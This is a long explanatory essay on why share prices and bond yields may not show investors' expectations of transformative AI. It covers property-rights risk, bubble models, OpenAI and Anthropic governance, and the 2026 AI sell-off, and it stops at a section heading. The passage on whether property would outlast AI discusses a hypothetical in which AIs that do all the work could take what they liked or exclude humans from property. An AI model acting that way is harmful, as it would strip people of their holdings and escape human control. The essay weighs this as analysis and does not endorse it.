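### When doubt about payment hides AI from share prices

A worked example shows how these risks affect prices. A share pays 1 in the ordinary future and 100 if transformative AI arrives, which has a 50% chance. After AI arrives, a dollar is worth one-twentieth as much as before. Ignoring discounting, the share's price is

P = (1 − p) + p × h × m × X.

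Here p is the chance of transformative AI, h is the chance that the claim is honoured, m is the value of a dollar afterwards, and X is the payoff. A safe bond pays 1 whether or not transformative AI arrives, so X is 1.

| What investors expect | Share price | Bond price |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 50% chance of AI, all claims honoured | 3.00 | 0.525 |
| 50% chance of AI, 20% chance that claims are honoured | 1.00 | 0.505 |
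| 50% chance of AI, 20% chance that this company wins | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| 50% chance of AI, a dollar then worth a tenth of a cent | 0.55 | 0.501 |
| 50% chance of extinction | 0.50 | 0.500 |

If investors are sure that their claims will be honoured, the share costs 3. If they think there is only a 20% chance of that, it costs 1, the same as if nobody expected AI, whether the chance of AI is 5% or 95%. If AI arrives, the payoff is a hundred times larger, but a dollar is worth a twentieth as much and investors have a one-in-five chance of being paid, so the three effects cancel.

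The bond price falls by about half whether claims are safe or doubtful. On a ten-year bond, that would add 6.4 percentage points to the annual yield if claims are safe and 6.8 points if they are doubtful. On a thirty-year bond, it would add a little over 2 points. Doubts about property rights reduce the bond's value only slightly, because investors already placed little value on it in the transformative future. In this example, such doubts could therefore explain why share prices show no sign of AI, but not why bond yields show none.

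An exception arises if governments seize shares but keep paying their own debts, and the gains from AI go to a small group other than the investors, or to the AIs themselves. Suppose investors have an 80% chance of losing their shares after AI arrives. If they lose them, they are slightly poorer than today and value an extra dollar as much as $1.20 today. The share still costs 1, but the bond costs 0.985, so neither price shows much sign of AI. If the government instead shared the gains among its citizens, bondholders would be rich too, and bond prices would fall.

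The 20% threshold also depends on the assumed payoff. If the share paid 1,000 after AI arrived, its price would stay at 1 only if investors saw a 2% chance of getting paid. Anyone who uses property-rights risk to explain steady share prices therefore has to assume either that investors seriously doubt they will be paid or that AI companies' payoffs grow only a little faster than the value of money falls.

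### Why a fund manager might ignore the end of the world

The investor Peter Thiel made a related argument about catastrophe in general in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, a 2008 essay on globalization and the threats to it. He reasoned that people who invest for the apocalypse miss out on profits if the world goes on, and their winnings are worthless if it ends. In his view, a fund manager gains nothing by thinking about nuclear war, because no funds would be left to manage afterwards.

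Thiel concluded that prices could still be high. He imagined a company whose shares will be worth $100 each if globalization succeeds, which has a one-in-ten chance, and where the alternative is too terrible to consider. In theory a share is worth $10, but investors might pay anything up to $100, because it will be worth that in every world where they survive. Vator describes the essay as an account of how an impending apocalypse might lead to financial bubbles. In an admiring post, *Peter Thiel’s Optimistic Thought Experiment*, Casnocha (2008) reports reading the essay twice without understanding how bubbles are connected to globalization.

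The effect of extinction risk on prices depends on who is buying. A saver who fears extinction can spend the money now instead of investing it, and so will pay less for every asset. A fund manager has to invest clients' money in something, and extinction would make every choice equally worthless, so the manager can compare assets only in the futures where somebody survives. With a 50% chance of extinction, savers in the example would pay 0.5 for either the share or the bond, while a manager who ignores the extinction future would pay 1.

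Chow and colleagues' claim that fear of extinction raises interest rates therefore depends on savers acting on that fear. Professional investors could all expect extinction without moving yields if their clients kept sending them money.

### Whether believers can do anything but spend

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to Chow and colleagues by arguing that too few savers would react in time. The critic accepted, for the sake of argument, that transformative AI means either extinction or widely shared explosive growth. In both cases money loses nearly all its value, so well-informed investors cannot get rich by betting that AI will arrive soon, and the sensible response is to spend more now.

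A few believers cannot spend enough to affect interest rates. The critic estimates the world's wealth at $500 trillion or more and its annual saving at roughly $30 trillion, which is between a quarter and a third of its output. If 10,000 rich believers each spent an extra million dollars a year, that saving would fall by about 0.03%. If 30 million people each spent an extra $20,000, it would fall by 2%. The critic therefore thinks that tens of millions of people would have to change their spending habits to move interest rates, and that rates reflect the views of the upper middle class in America and Europe more than those of the best-informed investors.

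The critic uses an imaginary machine to explain why traders would not price in transformative AI instead. Suppose a machine is certain to pay out $100, plus full compensation for the delay. Patient investors will pay nearly $100 for it today, even if they don't know when it will pay out. Now suppose it pays out one day after transformative AI arrives, when money is worthless. The last owner gains nothing, so nobody should buy the machine from the owner before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier sale. The machine is therefore worth nothing today unless its owner can find someone foolish enough to buy it.

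A bet against government bonds differs from this machine because short sellers make money on any day that yields rise, and can spend it while money still has value. Those who followed Chow and colleagues' suggestion at the end of 2022 were well ahead by late 2026, although transformative AI had not arrived. The critic accepts that rates could rise before it arrives but sees no reason to expect this unless very many people start saving less. On this view, the trade is a bet that most consumers will recognise what is coming early enough for the trader to enjoy the profit, and will respond by saving less. They might save more instead if they feared losing their jobs.

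The bet can still be a good one. Suppose the trader gains $50 if other investors come to agree in time and loses $15 in interest and fees if they don't. The bet is then worth making if the chance that they agree in time is above 23%. A believer who refuses it has to be confident that hardly anyone else will be persuaded before transformative AI arrives. That confidence is hard to defend for someone who expects years of visible progress in AI first.

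Besides spending or waiting, believers can sell bonds and buy AI companies' shares if they see a fair chance that the shares will pay off. This pushes bond yields up even if nobody consumes more. Shulman, who prefers AI shares to bets on interest rates, made a similar objection to the critic's argument, saying that many investors he knew were already betting on transformative AI this way because they gave weight to futures in which society is not completely overturned and property still matters. The critic agreed but replied that the argument had deliberately adopted Chow and colleagues' narrower definition, under which money loses its value in every case.

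Shulman's objection shows that believers have a reason to trade, but not that there are many of them. He thought investors with short timelines had too little money to set chip makers' share prices, let alone bond prices.

Another participant in that discussion said such a bet lacks the feedback that normally makes prices more accurate. People who know something usually profit from it, so they have more money for their next trade, and others notice and copy them. If the main payoff comes only when everyone is dead or rich, it comes too late to affect later trades in this way. Investors can still learn from smaller wins along the way, such as a good year for chip shares, but people who expect only strong chip sales profit from those too.

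### Bets that pay first

A believer can avoid the problem by collecting the money at the start. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to cause human extinction. If people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before then, so he can benefit from the bet even if AI kills everyone.

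The bet is a loan at a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year, and its payoff doesn't depend on anyone else changing their mind. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2%, he gains on average as long as the chance of extinction before 2030 is above 35%. Caplan gains if he gets repaid and could not have earned 5.5% safely elsewhere.

Such bets are hard to make on a large scale. Caplan had to trust Yudkowsky to pay up, but someone lending $10 million would want collateral, and a borrower who had spent the money would have none to offer. Selling bonds short does not solve this, because the broker holds the proceeds as security and demands an additional deposit.

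For most people, the nearest equivalent is a mortgage, since the house serves as collateral. Someone who borrows $100,000 at a real rate of 3% and repays it all after thirty years will owe $243,000. If there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless by then, the expected real cost of repayment is only $121,000, equivalent to a rate of about 0.6% a year. Shulman reported that cheap thirty-year mortgages were attractive to investors who expected transformative AI soon.

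If enough people borrowed on these terms, interest rates would rise, as Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. But lenders limit mortgages according to income and the value of the house, however sure the borrower is about AI. Bets paid up front therefore let believers profit but don't give them much influence over prices.

### What threatened property has sold for

Markets have priced threats to property before. On the eve of the American Civil War, Southerners held nearly four million people as property, at a market value of around $3 billion. *Betting on Secession* (Calomiris and Pritchett 2016) uses records of New Orleans slave sales from 1856 to 1861 to trace how buyers responded to political news. Prices fell by about a third from their 1860 peak as Southerners became more pessimistic about war and how it might end.

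If buyers had worried only about emancipation without compensation, a fall of a third would mean they put the chance of it at about one in three. But they also had reason to fear that war would disrupt the cotton trade, so their estimate was probably lower. They might also have hoped for compensation, since Britain had paid slave owners £20 million when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. In 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States without compensating the owners.

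Buyers of enslaved people had recognised the threat of abolition years before it came but had greatly underestimated it. Owners who foresaw abolition and sold for gold kept their wealth. Those who sold for Confederate money and held on to it lost the proceeds despite their correct forecast, because the currency became worthless when the South was defeated.

French savers had lent heavily to the Tsar's government by buying its bonds, and in February 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated its debts. In *Hope Springs Eternal* (2006), John Landon-Lane and Kim Oosterlinck studied the bonds in Paris, where their prices did not collapse after the repudiation. Investors could still hope that the Bolsheviks would lose power or that the French government would compensate them. In the 1990s Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a tiny fraction of what the bonds had promised.

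In both cases, investors put some value on the chance that a claim would survive, but they overestimated that chance. If they made the same mistake about AI, property-rights risk would lower share prices by less than it should, and could not easily hide a widespread expectation of transformative AI. But each case involved only one kind of property, and a trader in London could bet against it and collect in money that held its value. Neither case shows what investors would do if they thought every claim was at risk.

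### What AI developers tell their investors

Mint's *‘Investing in OpenAI is high risk’* reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had warned investors on its website that they could lose their capital, and that it might be hard to predict what role money would play once AGI exists. In the same notice, OpenAI advised them to view an investment in the spirit of a donation and said that its duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

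When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it also capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit that controlled it. The cap matters most if transformative AI arrives. If a dollar is then worth one-twentieth of what it is today, an investor who reaches the cap ends up with five times the original stake in today's terms. If a dollar is worth a thousandth as much, that investor has lost 90%, however much the company earns.

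In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. He argued that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not with many strong competitors. Investors in OpenAI's two most recent funding rounds had reportedly secured the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it did not loosen the non-profit's control in time. They evidently cared about their share of a large success, which they would not have done if they expected money to be meaningless by then. Control still lies with the OpenAI Foundation, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time.

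Anthropic's public shareholders have even less say over what happens to their claims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it listed its shares, explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. A single share belonging to the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

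The founders' share was a late addition to the filing. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares seven drafts and finds no such share in the first. The share also has no fixed end date. Thezvi expects the founders' control to lapse eventually, but only well after the date when Anthropic expects the singularity. If so, the founders and the trustees will decide how much of any enormous profit reaches shareholders, subject to government action.

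The company warns investors that this could cost them money. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a draft said that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of the shares on sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* adds that Anthropic might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. The filing also mentions three of the four ways to go unpaid:

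- **Extinction.** It says that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.
- **Taxes.** It lists taxes aimed specifically at AI among the risks to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.
- **The wrong company.** Its plan is to use AI to build better AI, and thezvi reads the filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

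These warnings are weak evidence of how likely the company thinks each outcome is. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have an incentive to do so, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over later.

The risk of not being paid did not deter buyers of Anthropic's shares. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them not to see the investment in "purely transactional terms", and that about half of the institutions that applied for shares got none. Buyers may have thought the risk was small, or expected to sell long before it mattered.

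The price gives some idea of how small buyers must think the risk is. An annual profit of $233 billion would justify Anthropic's first closing price, but only if shareholders could keep it. If buyers saw only a 20% chance of that, the profit would have to be nearly $1.2 trillion. They can therefore have serious doubts about whether property rights will hold in the 2030s only if they expect Anthropic to become far larger than Google.

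### Proposals to tax or share the gains

Several people, including the heads of companies that would pay, have proposed milder ways to share the gains from AI than outright seizure. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman suggested that large companies give 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund that would pay every American adult. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became very large relative to the world economy. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for rapid economic disruption that included taxing the text AI models produce and giving governments stakes in AI through national wealth funds. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

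Under Altman's proposal, an investor who started with 100 shares in a company would in effect have 78 after ten years and 47 after thirty. If investors would otherwise pay 20 times annual profits for the company, the tax would reduce that to about 13 times. In the worked example, a tax that cut the payoff after AI by a third would lower the share price from 3 to about 2.2. Investors would still pay more than twice what they would with no prospect of AI.

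To bring the price down to 1, the government would have to take 80% of the payoff. The United States came close to this during the Second World War, when it taxed companies' excess profits at up to 95% but limited their total tax to about 80% of income. Voters accepted that in an emergency, and they might also see an emergency in an economy where a few companies earned most of the income. Sergey thinks that no government would let one company's shareholders keep nearly all the value in the world, and gives them only a 20% chance of keeping enough to justify any investment made today.

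But governments that want powerful AI also need investors. Shulman points out that a group of governments would build AGI sooner and more safely with more computing power and talent, so they have reason to promise that whoever supplies these will be paid afterwards. Once AGI exists, though, they need new investors less and have less reason to keep the promise.

### Whether property would outlast AI

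Taxes depend on human governments still being in charge. If AIs do nearly all the work and could take what they liked, people would keep their property only if the AIs had some reason to respect it.

Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, thinks AIs would have a reason to respect human property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he compares this to Alaska. Property there is worth something like a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states have the votes to amend the constitution and the strength to take it. They don't take it because everyone else would worry about being next, and people who expect to lose what they own stop working and investing.

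Assadi also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. The example shows how much damage mass confiscation can do. It is weaker evidence that AIs would avoid confiscation, since the Bolsheviks went ahead with it and Lenin expected it to produce the greatest state in the world within six months.

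Filan objects that the analogy with Alaska breaks down once people produce nothing. Property rights are useful because they encourage valuable work and help the people who do it coordinate. If AIs did all of that work, they could exclude people and keep property rights among themselves. An AI that still did useful work would have no reason to think it would be excluded next.

Assadi replies that AIs become obsolete too. If there were three generations of AI, each more capable than the last, the oldest could foresee that newer models would eventually do everything better, leaving it with savings but no useful work, just like the people in this scenario. It would therefore have reason to oppose any rule that lets the productive confiscate the property of the unproductive. Filan suggests that AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, since engineers can inspect and alter an AI's workings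 more easily than a human brain. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded as well.

Assadi's argument works only if the older AIs have enough power to matter and if they care what happens to them after they become obsolete. He proposes giving property rights only to AIs with lasting goals, which would help meet the second condition. He also argues that even a much weaker group can do serious damage to whoever tries to confiscate its property, as insurgents have often shown.

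If Assadi is right, people could live off land, shares and other assets indefinitely, and a correct bet on AI could pay out. But the best bet might not be an AI company. In his scheme AIs own themselves and can demand wages, so people could own almost anything except the AIs. He compares this to emancipation, after which slave owners kept their other property but not the slaves. Shareholders in an AI company could find that property rights had survived but that much of the income they had paid for now belonged to the AIs.

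## Whether fear of a bubble keeps AI out of prices

The online commenter who thought a correct bet on AGI might never pay also gave the possibility of an AI bubble as a reason for traders to leave AGI out of prices. In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than its likely earnings justify, usually because they hope to sell it for even more. AI shares could well be in a bubble, but doubt about AGI does not by itself keep AGI out of prices.

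Suppose a share will be worth $200 if AGI arrives and $50 if it doesn't, and traders put the chance of AGI at 40%. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, the share is worth

0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $50 = $110.

If traders left AGI out, the share would cost $50. Anyone could then buy it with no chance of a loss and an average gain of $60, so buyers would bid up the price. Even if traders saw only a 10% chance of AGI, the share would still cost $65. Investors who dislike risk would pay less. If they wanted to gain 25% on average, they would pay $88 instead of $110. The price would fall to $50 only if traders were certain that AGI won't arrive or that it won't benefit them.

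Traders who pay $110 for the share in this example are not making a mistake, because they know that it will probably fall to $50. If it does, many people will say that it was a bubble.

### When doubt could hold a price down

The commenter's argument works better for traders who can't wait. Imagine that the share does cost $50, and a fund manager who thinks it is worth $110 has to show results within a year. The manager sees a 10% chance that other traders will come to agree by then and push the price to $110. There is also a 25% chance that talk of a bubble will push it down to $30. Otherwise it stays at $50. The average gain is

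0.10 × $60 − 0.25 × $20 = $1,

or 2%, while ten-year US government bonds yielded about 5% in early December 2026. The manager buys the bonds, even though the share looks likely to be worth far more in the long run. The economists James Dow and Gary Gorton described this behaviour in 1994, in a model where traders with short horizons use only information that they expect to move prices soon.

A fund that has borrowed money, or whose clients withdraw theirs, may have to sell before its forecast comes true, so a careful manager buys fewer shares from the start.

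These pressures could keep the price at $50 only if nearly every potential buyer faced them. A company founder or a university endowment can wait ten years, and at $50 either could expect to more than double their money. The same pressures discourage traders from betting against overpriced shares, because the price may rise further before it falls. In theory, short horizons can therefore leave AI shares either too cheap or too expensive.

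### Why informed traders may ride a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why traders may hold shares that they know are overpriced. In the model, a new technology makes share prices grow unusually fast. At some point the companies' prospects no longer justify this growth, but overoptimistic investors keep buying. Informed traders notice the overpricing one after another, and none knows how many others have already noticed. The price collapses when enough of them have sold, or when the bubble reaches its maximum size.

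If all the informed traders noticed at the same moment, each would try to sell just before the others and the bubble would burst immediately. But a trader who may be among the first to notice can expect the price to keep rising for a while. It pays to hold the shares as long as

h < (g − r) / β.

Here h is the rate at which the trader expects a crash, g is the growth of the share price, r is the safe interest rate, and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. If the price grows by 20% a year, the safe rate is 5%, and a crash would wipe out 30%, the trader should stay until the chance of a crash reaches about 4% a month. At that point, the extra gain from staying another month (1.25%) equals the expected loss.

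The bubble lasts longer if traders notice it at very different times. The table shows the model's results for a boom in which share prices grow 15 percentage points faster than the safe interest rate. Each year there is a 5% chance that the boom stops being justified. The bubble ends once half of the informed traders have sold, or after five years at the latest. All times except the wait are measured from the moment shares become overpriced.

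| Time until every informed trader has noticed | Time until half have noticed | Each trader's wait before selling | Time until the crash | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 3 months | 2.2 years | 29% |
| 8 years | 4 years | 14 months | 5 years | 53% |

In the second row, informed traders never burst the bubble. It collapses on its own when it reaches its maximum size, and by then just under half of them have sold.

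Traders in this position watch for events that might make everyone else sell. A piece of news can therefore make prices fall much further than its content warrants, because everyone sees it at the same time.

The model explains why shares can stay too expensive, but gives little reason for AI shares to stay too cheap. Traders who sell an overpriced share too early miss further gains, but those who buy an underpriced share too early usually just have to wait, unless the price keeps falling or they borrowed the money.

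### What hedge funds did in the dot-com boom

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examines the US shares that 53 hedge fund managers reported owning between 1998 and 2000. It focuses on the 20% of Nasdaq companies whose shares were most expensive relative to sales. These shares quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of their gains by the end of that year.

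The hedge funds mostly bought. In the third quarter of 1999 they increased their holdings of these technology shares from 16% to 29% of their portfolios, while the shares went from 14% to 17% of the whole market. Over the next five months the shares almost doubled in price. At the peak, technology made up 31% of the funds' shareholdings and 21% of the market.

The reports left out bets against shares, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked whether the funds' returns rose and fell with technology shares. They did, so the funds had not cancelled out their holdings with unreported bets. Only funds that specialised in betting against shares bet against technology overall, and they did not target it specifically until the second half of 1999.

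On average, the funds' stake in a technology company was largest one quarter before its share price peaked, and they had sold about 25% of it by the end of the peak quarter. Their technology shares beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but their other shares did no better than average. Brunnermeier and Nagel conclude that the managers understood that technology was overpriced, though with only twelve quarters of data, luck remains a possible explanation.

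Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy internet shares. Investors withdrew about 25% of one Tiger fund's assets in the last quarter of 1999, and Robertson announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. Soros Fund Management instead raised its technology holdings from less than 20% of its stock portfolio to about 60% in a single quarter, and attracted new money. But its manager, Stanley Druckenmiller, stayed invested too long and resigned in April 2000. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

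Fear of a bubble therefore did not keep hopes for the internet out of share prices. Tiger acted on that fear and had to close. If traders treat AI the same way, share prices will reflect more optimism about AI than the best-informed traders feel. But this is only one episode, and the hedge funds owned 0.3% of the US stock market, so they could hardly have caused the boom. They were also betting on what other people would pay in a few months, and skill at that would not help them much in judging the chance of AGI by 2040.

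### How prices can crash without anyone being wrong

Share prices can also rise and crash because a technology succeeds. Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, show how this can happen even if every investor is rational.

At first, only a few small companies use a new technology, and nobody knows how productive it is. If it disappoints, few people besides their shareholders lose much. Investors can reduce this risk by owning many other shares, so they demand little extra return for bearing it. If the technology looks productive, the rest of the economy may adopt it, and a disappointment would then make nearly everyone poorer at once. Owning other shares no longer protects investors from this risk, so they pay less for shares that depend on the technology.

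Suppose a share will pay $200 if the technology succeeds and $50 if it disappoints. At first investors see a one-in-fifteen chance of success, and good news later raises it to one in two. While the technology is small, investors value a dollar the same in both cases. Once the whole economy depends on it, a dollar is worth 50 cents to them if the technology succeeds, because everyone is rich, and $1.50 if it disappoints.

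| Stage | Average payout | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| Small and unproven | $60 | $60 |
| Promising but still small | $125 | $125 |
| Adopted throughout the economy | $125 | $87.50 |

The price doubles on good news and then falls by 30%, although the average payout has not changed since the peak. Investors could not have profited by selling at $125 unless they knew that adoption was coming, because the price would not have fallen if the technology had stayed small. Pástor and Veronesi therefore say that such bubbles can be seen afterwards but not predicted.

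"Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices" finds support for its model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and the internet from 1992 to 2005. In the model, share prices rise and fall most when a technology is very uncertain and spreads fast, which describes AI well. Two technologies are a small sample, though, and share prices alone can't show whether investors in 1999 were rational.

### When a bubble pays for lasting investment

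High share prices can also help bring about the growth that investors expect. They encourage AI companies to build more data centres, which remain after prices fall. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that a temporary bubble can therefore leave the economy permanently richer.

In Caballero's model, AI takes over some of the work that people do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. The richer these owners become, the larger the part of their income they save, and this pushes down interest rates. In the long run,

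interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW),

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θ is 0.5, the rate falls from 2% to 1% as wealth rises from 2 to 6. Cheaper money makes it worthwhile to keep data centres that would not have earned enough before.

The economy can therefore settle with either little AI capital and higher interest rates, or a lot of AI capital and lower rates. If it starts with little, rational investors will not move it to the richer state, because share prices based on realistic returns don't justify building enough new AI capital.

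Overoptimistic investors can. Suppose they think that AI capital will earn x percentage points a year more than it really will. They bid up share prices, companies build faster, and interest rates rise for a time because construction uses up savings. Disappointing results then gradually correct the mistake:

x after t years = x₀ / (1 + ht),

where h is how fast investors learn at the start. If they begin with an error of 6 points and h is 0.5, the error is 3 points after two years and 2 points after four. Meanwhile, the boom needs less optimism to continue as companies install more equipment. Once there is enough, it needs none.

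The outcome depends on which happens first:

- **Good outcome.** Companies install enough equipment before investors lose their optimism. Share prices fall from their peak, but the equipment stays in use. Wages end up higher and interest rates lower than before the boom, though workers receive a smaller part of total income.
- **Bad outcome.** Investors become realistic too soon. Share prices crash, companies stop replacing some of their equipment, and the economy slowly returns to where it began.

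In either case, wages in the model never fall below their starting level. Capital owners finance the boom by consuming less while it lasts, and they bear the loss when prices fall.

Caballero changed the argument during 2026. In the May version, high valuations are rational as long as investors collectively believe in them, and the extra saving helps to justify them. In the July version, rational investors can't start the boom, so the saving supports only the economy that remains afterwards. People who cite the theory to defend today's share prices are relying on the May version.

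Caballero does not estimate how close the United States is to having enough AI capital. A short boom may also leave less behind than the model suggests, because AI chips last only about four years. If companies stopped replacing them, the country would soon be left mainly with buildings and power connections.

### The dispute over an AI bubble

Many people who call AI a bubble think investors expect too much from AGI, which would mean that prices already include it. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that companies plan to spend $5 trillion on data centres from 2026 to 2030 because they believe more chips and data will produce AGI. Storm expects this strategy to fail and the bubble to pop. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) similarly describes the boom as a trillion-dollar bet that superintelligence is imminent. But investors who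 expect neither AGI nor superintelligence could still pay Anthropic's price if they thought the company would become another Google.

Officials have warned of a crash without taking a position on AGI. In October 2025, as Goldman reported, the Bank of England compared US share valuations to those near the peak of the dot-com boom, and the head of the International Monetary Fund said optimism about AI could "turn abruptly." Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, countered that richer companies were paying for this boom and that their investment was productive. By May 2026 the Nasdaq was setting records again, so anyone who sold after the warnings missed further gains.

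Another concern is that AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its largest customers. The next month, the chip maker AMD promised OpenAI up to 160 million of its shares for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough AMD chips and met other targets. If a supplier gives a customer $10 billion and the customer spends it all on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion in sales although no outside buyer has paid anything. If the customer then fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its future sales. Makers of telecoms equipment lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and later suffered both losses. Such deals make a crash more damaging, but they can be sensible if the customer eventually earns enough from its users.

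OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?*. But Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) cites the analyst Nicholas Mersch, who says this boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the new data centres. In the dot-com era, telecoms companies laid cables that stayed unused for years. Heavy use today is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that customers will pay enough to cover the cost.

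Researchers have also looked for a bubble in share prices themselves. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) uses statistical methods to date periods of exuberance in the shares of technology and chip companies. Such tests detect accelerating price growth, which could also happen if investors kept receiving good news about AGI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) concludes that no single test can settle the question, and that a technology can transform the economy even if investors put too much money into it at first.

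### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares had already fallen and recovered several times in 2026. Investing News Network lists several triggers, including a Google method for running AI with less memory, which hurt memory-chip makers, and a cheap model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The falls that began in October lasted longer, and by 3 December Nvidia had lost 35% of its market value.

| Date in 2026 | Size of the fall | Reported causes |
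|---|---|---|
| October | Alphabet down almost 13% in one day | Slower growth in search, fear of competition from AI |
| 5 November | S&P 500 down 4.4%, chip shares down as much as 11.2% during the day | Election results that threatened data centre construction, doubts about financing and returns |
| 4 December | Nasdaq down 2.4%, chip shares down 6.4% | OpenAI's missed sales target, political and regulatory trouble at Nvidia |

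The November fall followed the US midterm elections. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links it to voters' support for limits on data centres. The fall took the Nasdaq into a correction, at least 10% below its recent peak. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported during trading that the hundred largest companies on the Nasdaq were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value that day. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the US data centre capacity expected in 2028.

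Lenders were worried too. CoreWeave borrows heavily to build the data centres it rents out, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Its shares fell 12% that day and about 11% on the morning of 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's sales.

The December fall was smaller. RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) notes that the Nasdaq still ended that week 0.2% higher. NDTV Profit cautions that slower growth at OpenAI does not mean demand for AI has collapsed or that the whole industry will order fewer chips.

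### What a crash would reveal about AGI

The share in the first example cost $110. If it falls to $80, investors may have become less confident that AGI will arrive, but any one of the other changes below would have the same effect.

| What investors change their minds about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 40% | 20% |
| Value of the share if AGI arrives | $200 | $125 |
| Value of the share if AGI does not arrive | $50 | $0 |
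| Value today of a dollar received after AGI | $1 | 62.5 cents |

A new tax on AI profits or stronger competition would lower the share's value if AGI arrives, as would weak sales of today's chatbots if it doesn't. The last row resembles the crash that Pástor and Veronesi describe, in which investors pay less for the share because AI has come to matter to the whole economy. The price can also fall without anyone changing their mind, as when Situational Awareness had to sell $16 billion of shares in July.

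The news behind the autumn sell-off mostly concerned elections, financing and sales over the next few years. It gave investors good reason to pay less for AI companies but little reason to think AGI was impossible. But limits on data centres could delay AGI, and slow sales might mean the latest models are less capable than investors had hoped.

A fall in September was more directly related to the pace of AI. Investing News Network reports that AI and chip shares fell worldwide after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and other industry leaders agreed. This suggests that investors had been counting on rapid progress. But slower development would also mean fewer chip orders, and chip shares recovered within about a week.

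Government bonds, whose payments are fixed, could help distinguish between these explanations. On 4 December, the ten-year Treasury yield fell about seven basis points. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* attributes this partly to investors moving money out of technology shares and partly to that day's weak US jobs report. Both could have lowered the yield without investors changing their views about AGI.

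Even a much deeper crash would be weak evidence that AI will not transform the economy. The Nasdaq did not regain its March 2000 peak until 2015, and by then billions of people were using the internet. Investors in 1999 were right that the internet would spread, but they paid too much for the companies.

A crash could still delay AGI by making it harder for companies to pay for research and data centres. Investors who then expected AGI later than before might be right, but only because the crash had slowed the work.

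## Which way interest rates should move if transformative AI is expected

Inferring investors' expectations about AI from bond yields requires knowing how those expectations should affect yields. Chow and colleagues think real interest rates should rise, because people who expect AI to make them rich or cause human extinction have little reason to save. Other economists accept that AI may transform the economy but think rates could stay flat or even fall. If they are right, investors could expect transformative AI without today's yields showing it.

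AI can change how much people want to save and how much people, companies and governments want to borrow. It can also change how safe government bonds seem to lenders.

This section is about the return after inflation that investors will demand over decades. News reports often cover a different dispute, about how AI should affect the short-term rate that a central bank sets. *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, by the economist Paul Krugman, criticises Kevin Warsh, now head of the Federal Reserve, and other officials for arguing that AI will make goods cheaper, reduce inflation and so justify rate cuts now.

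### Demand for capital

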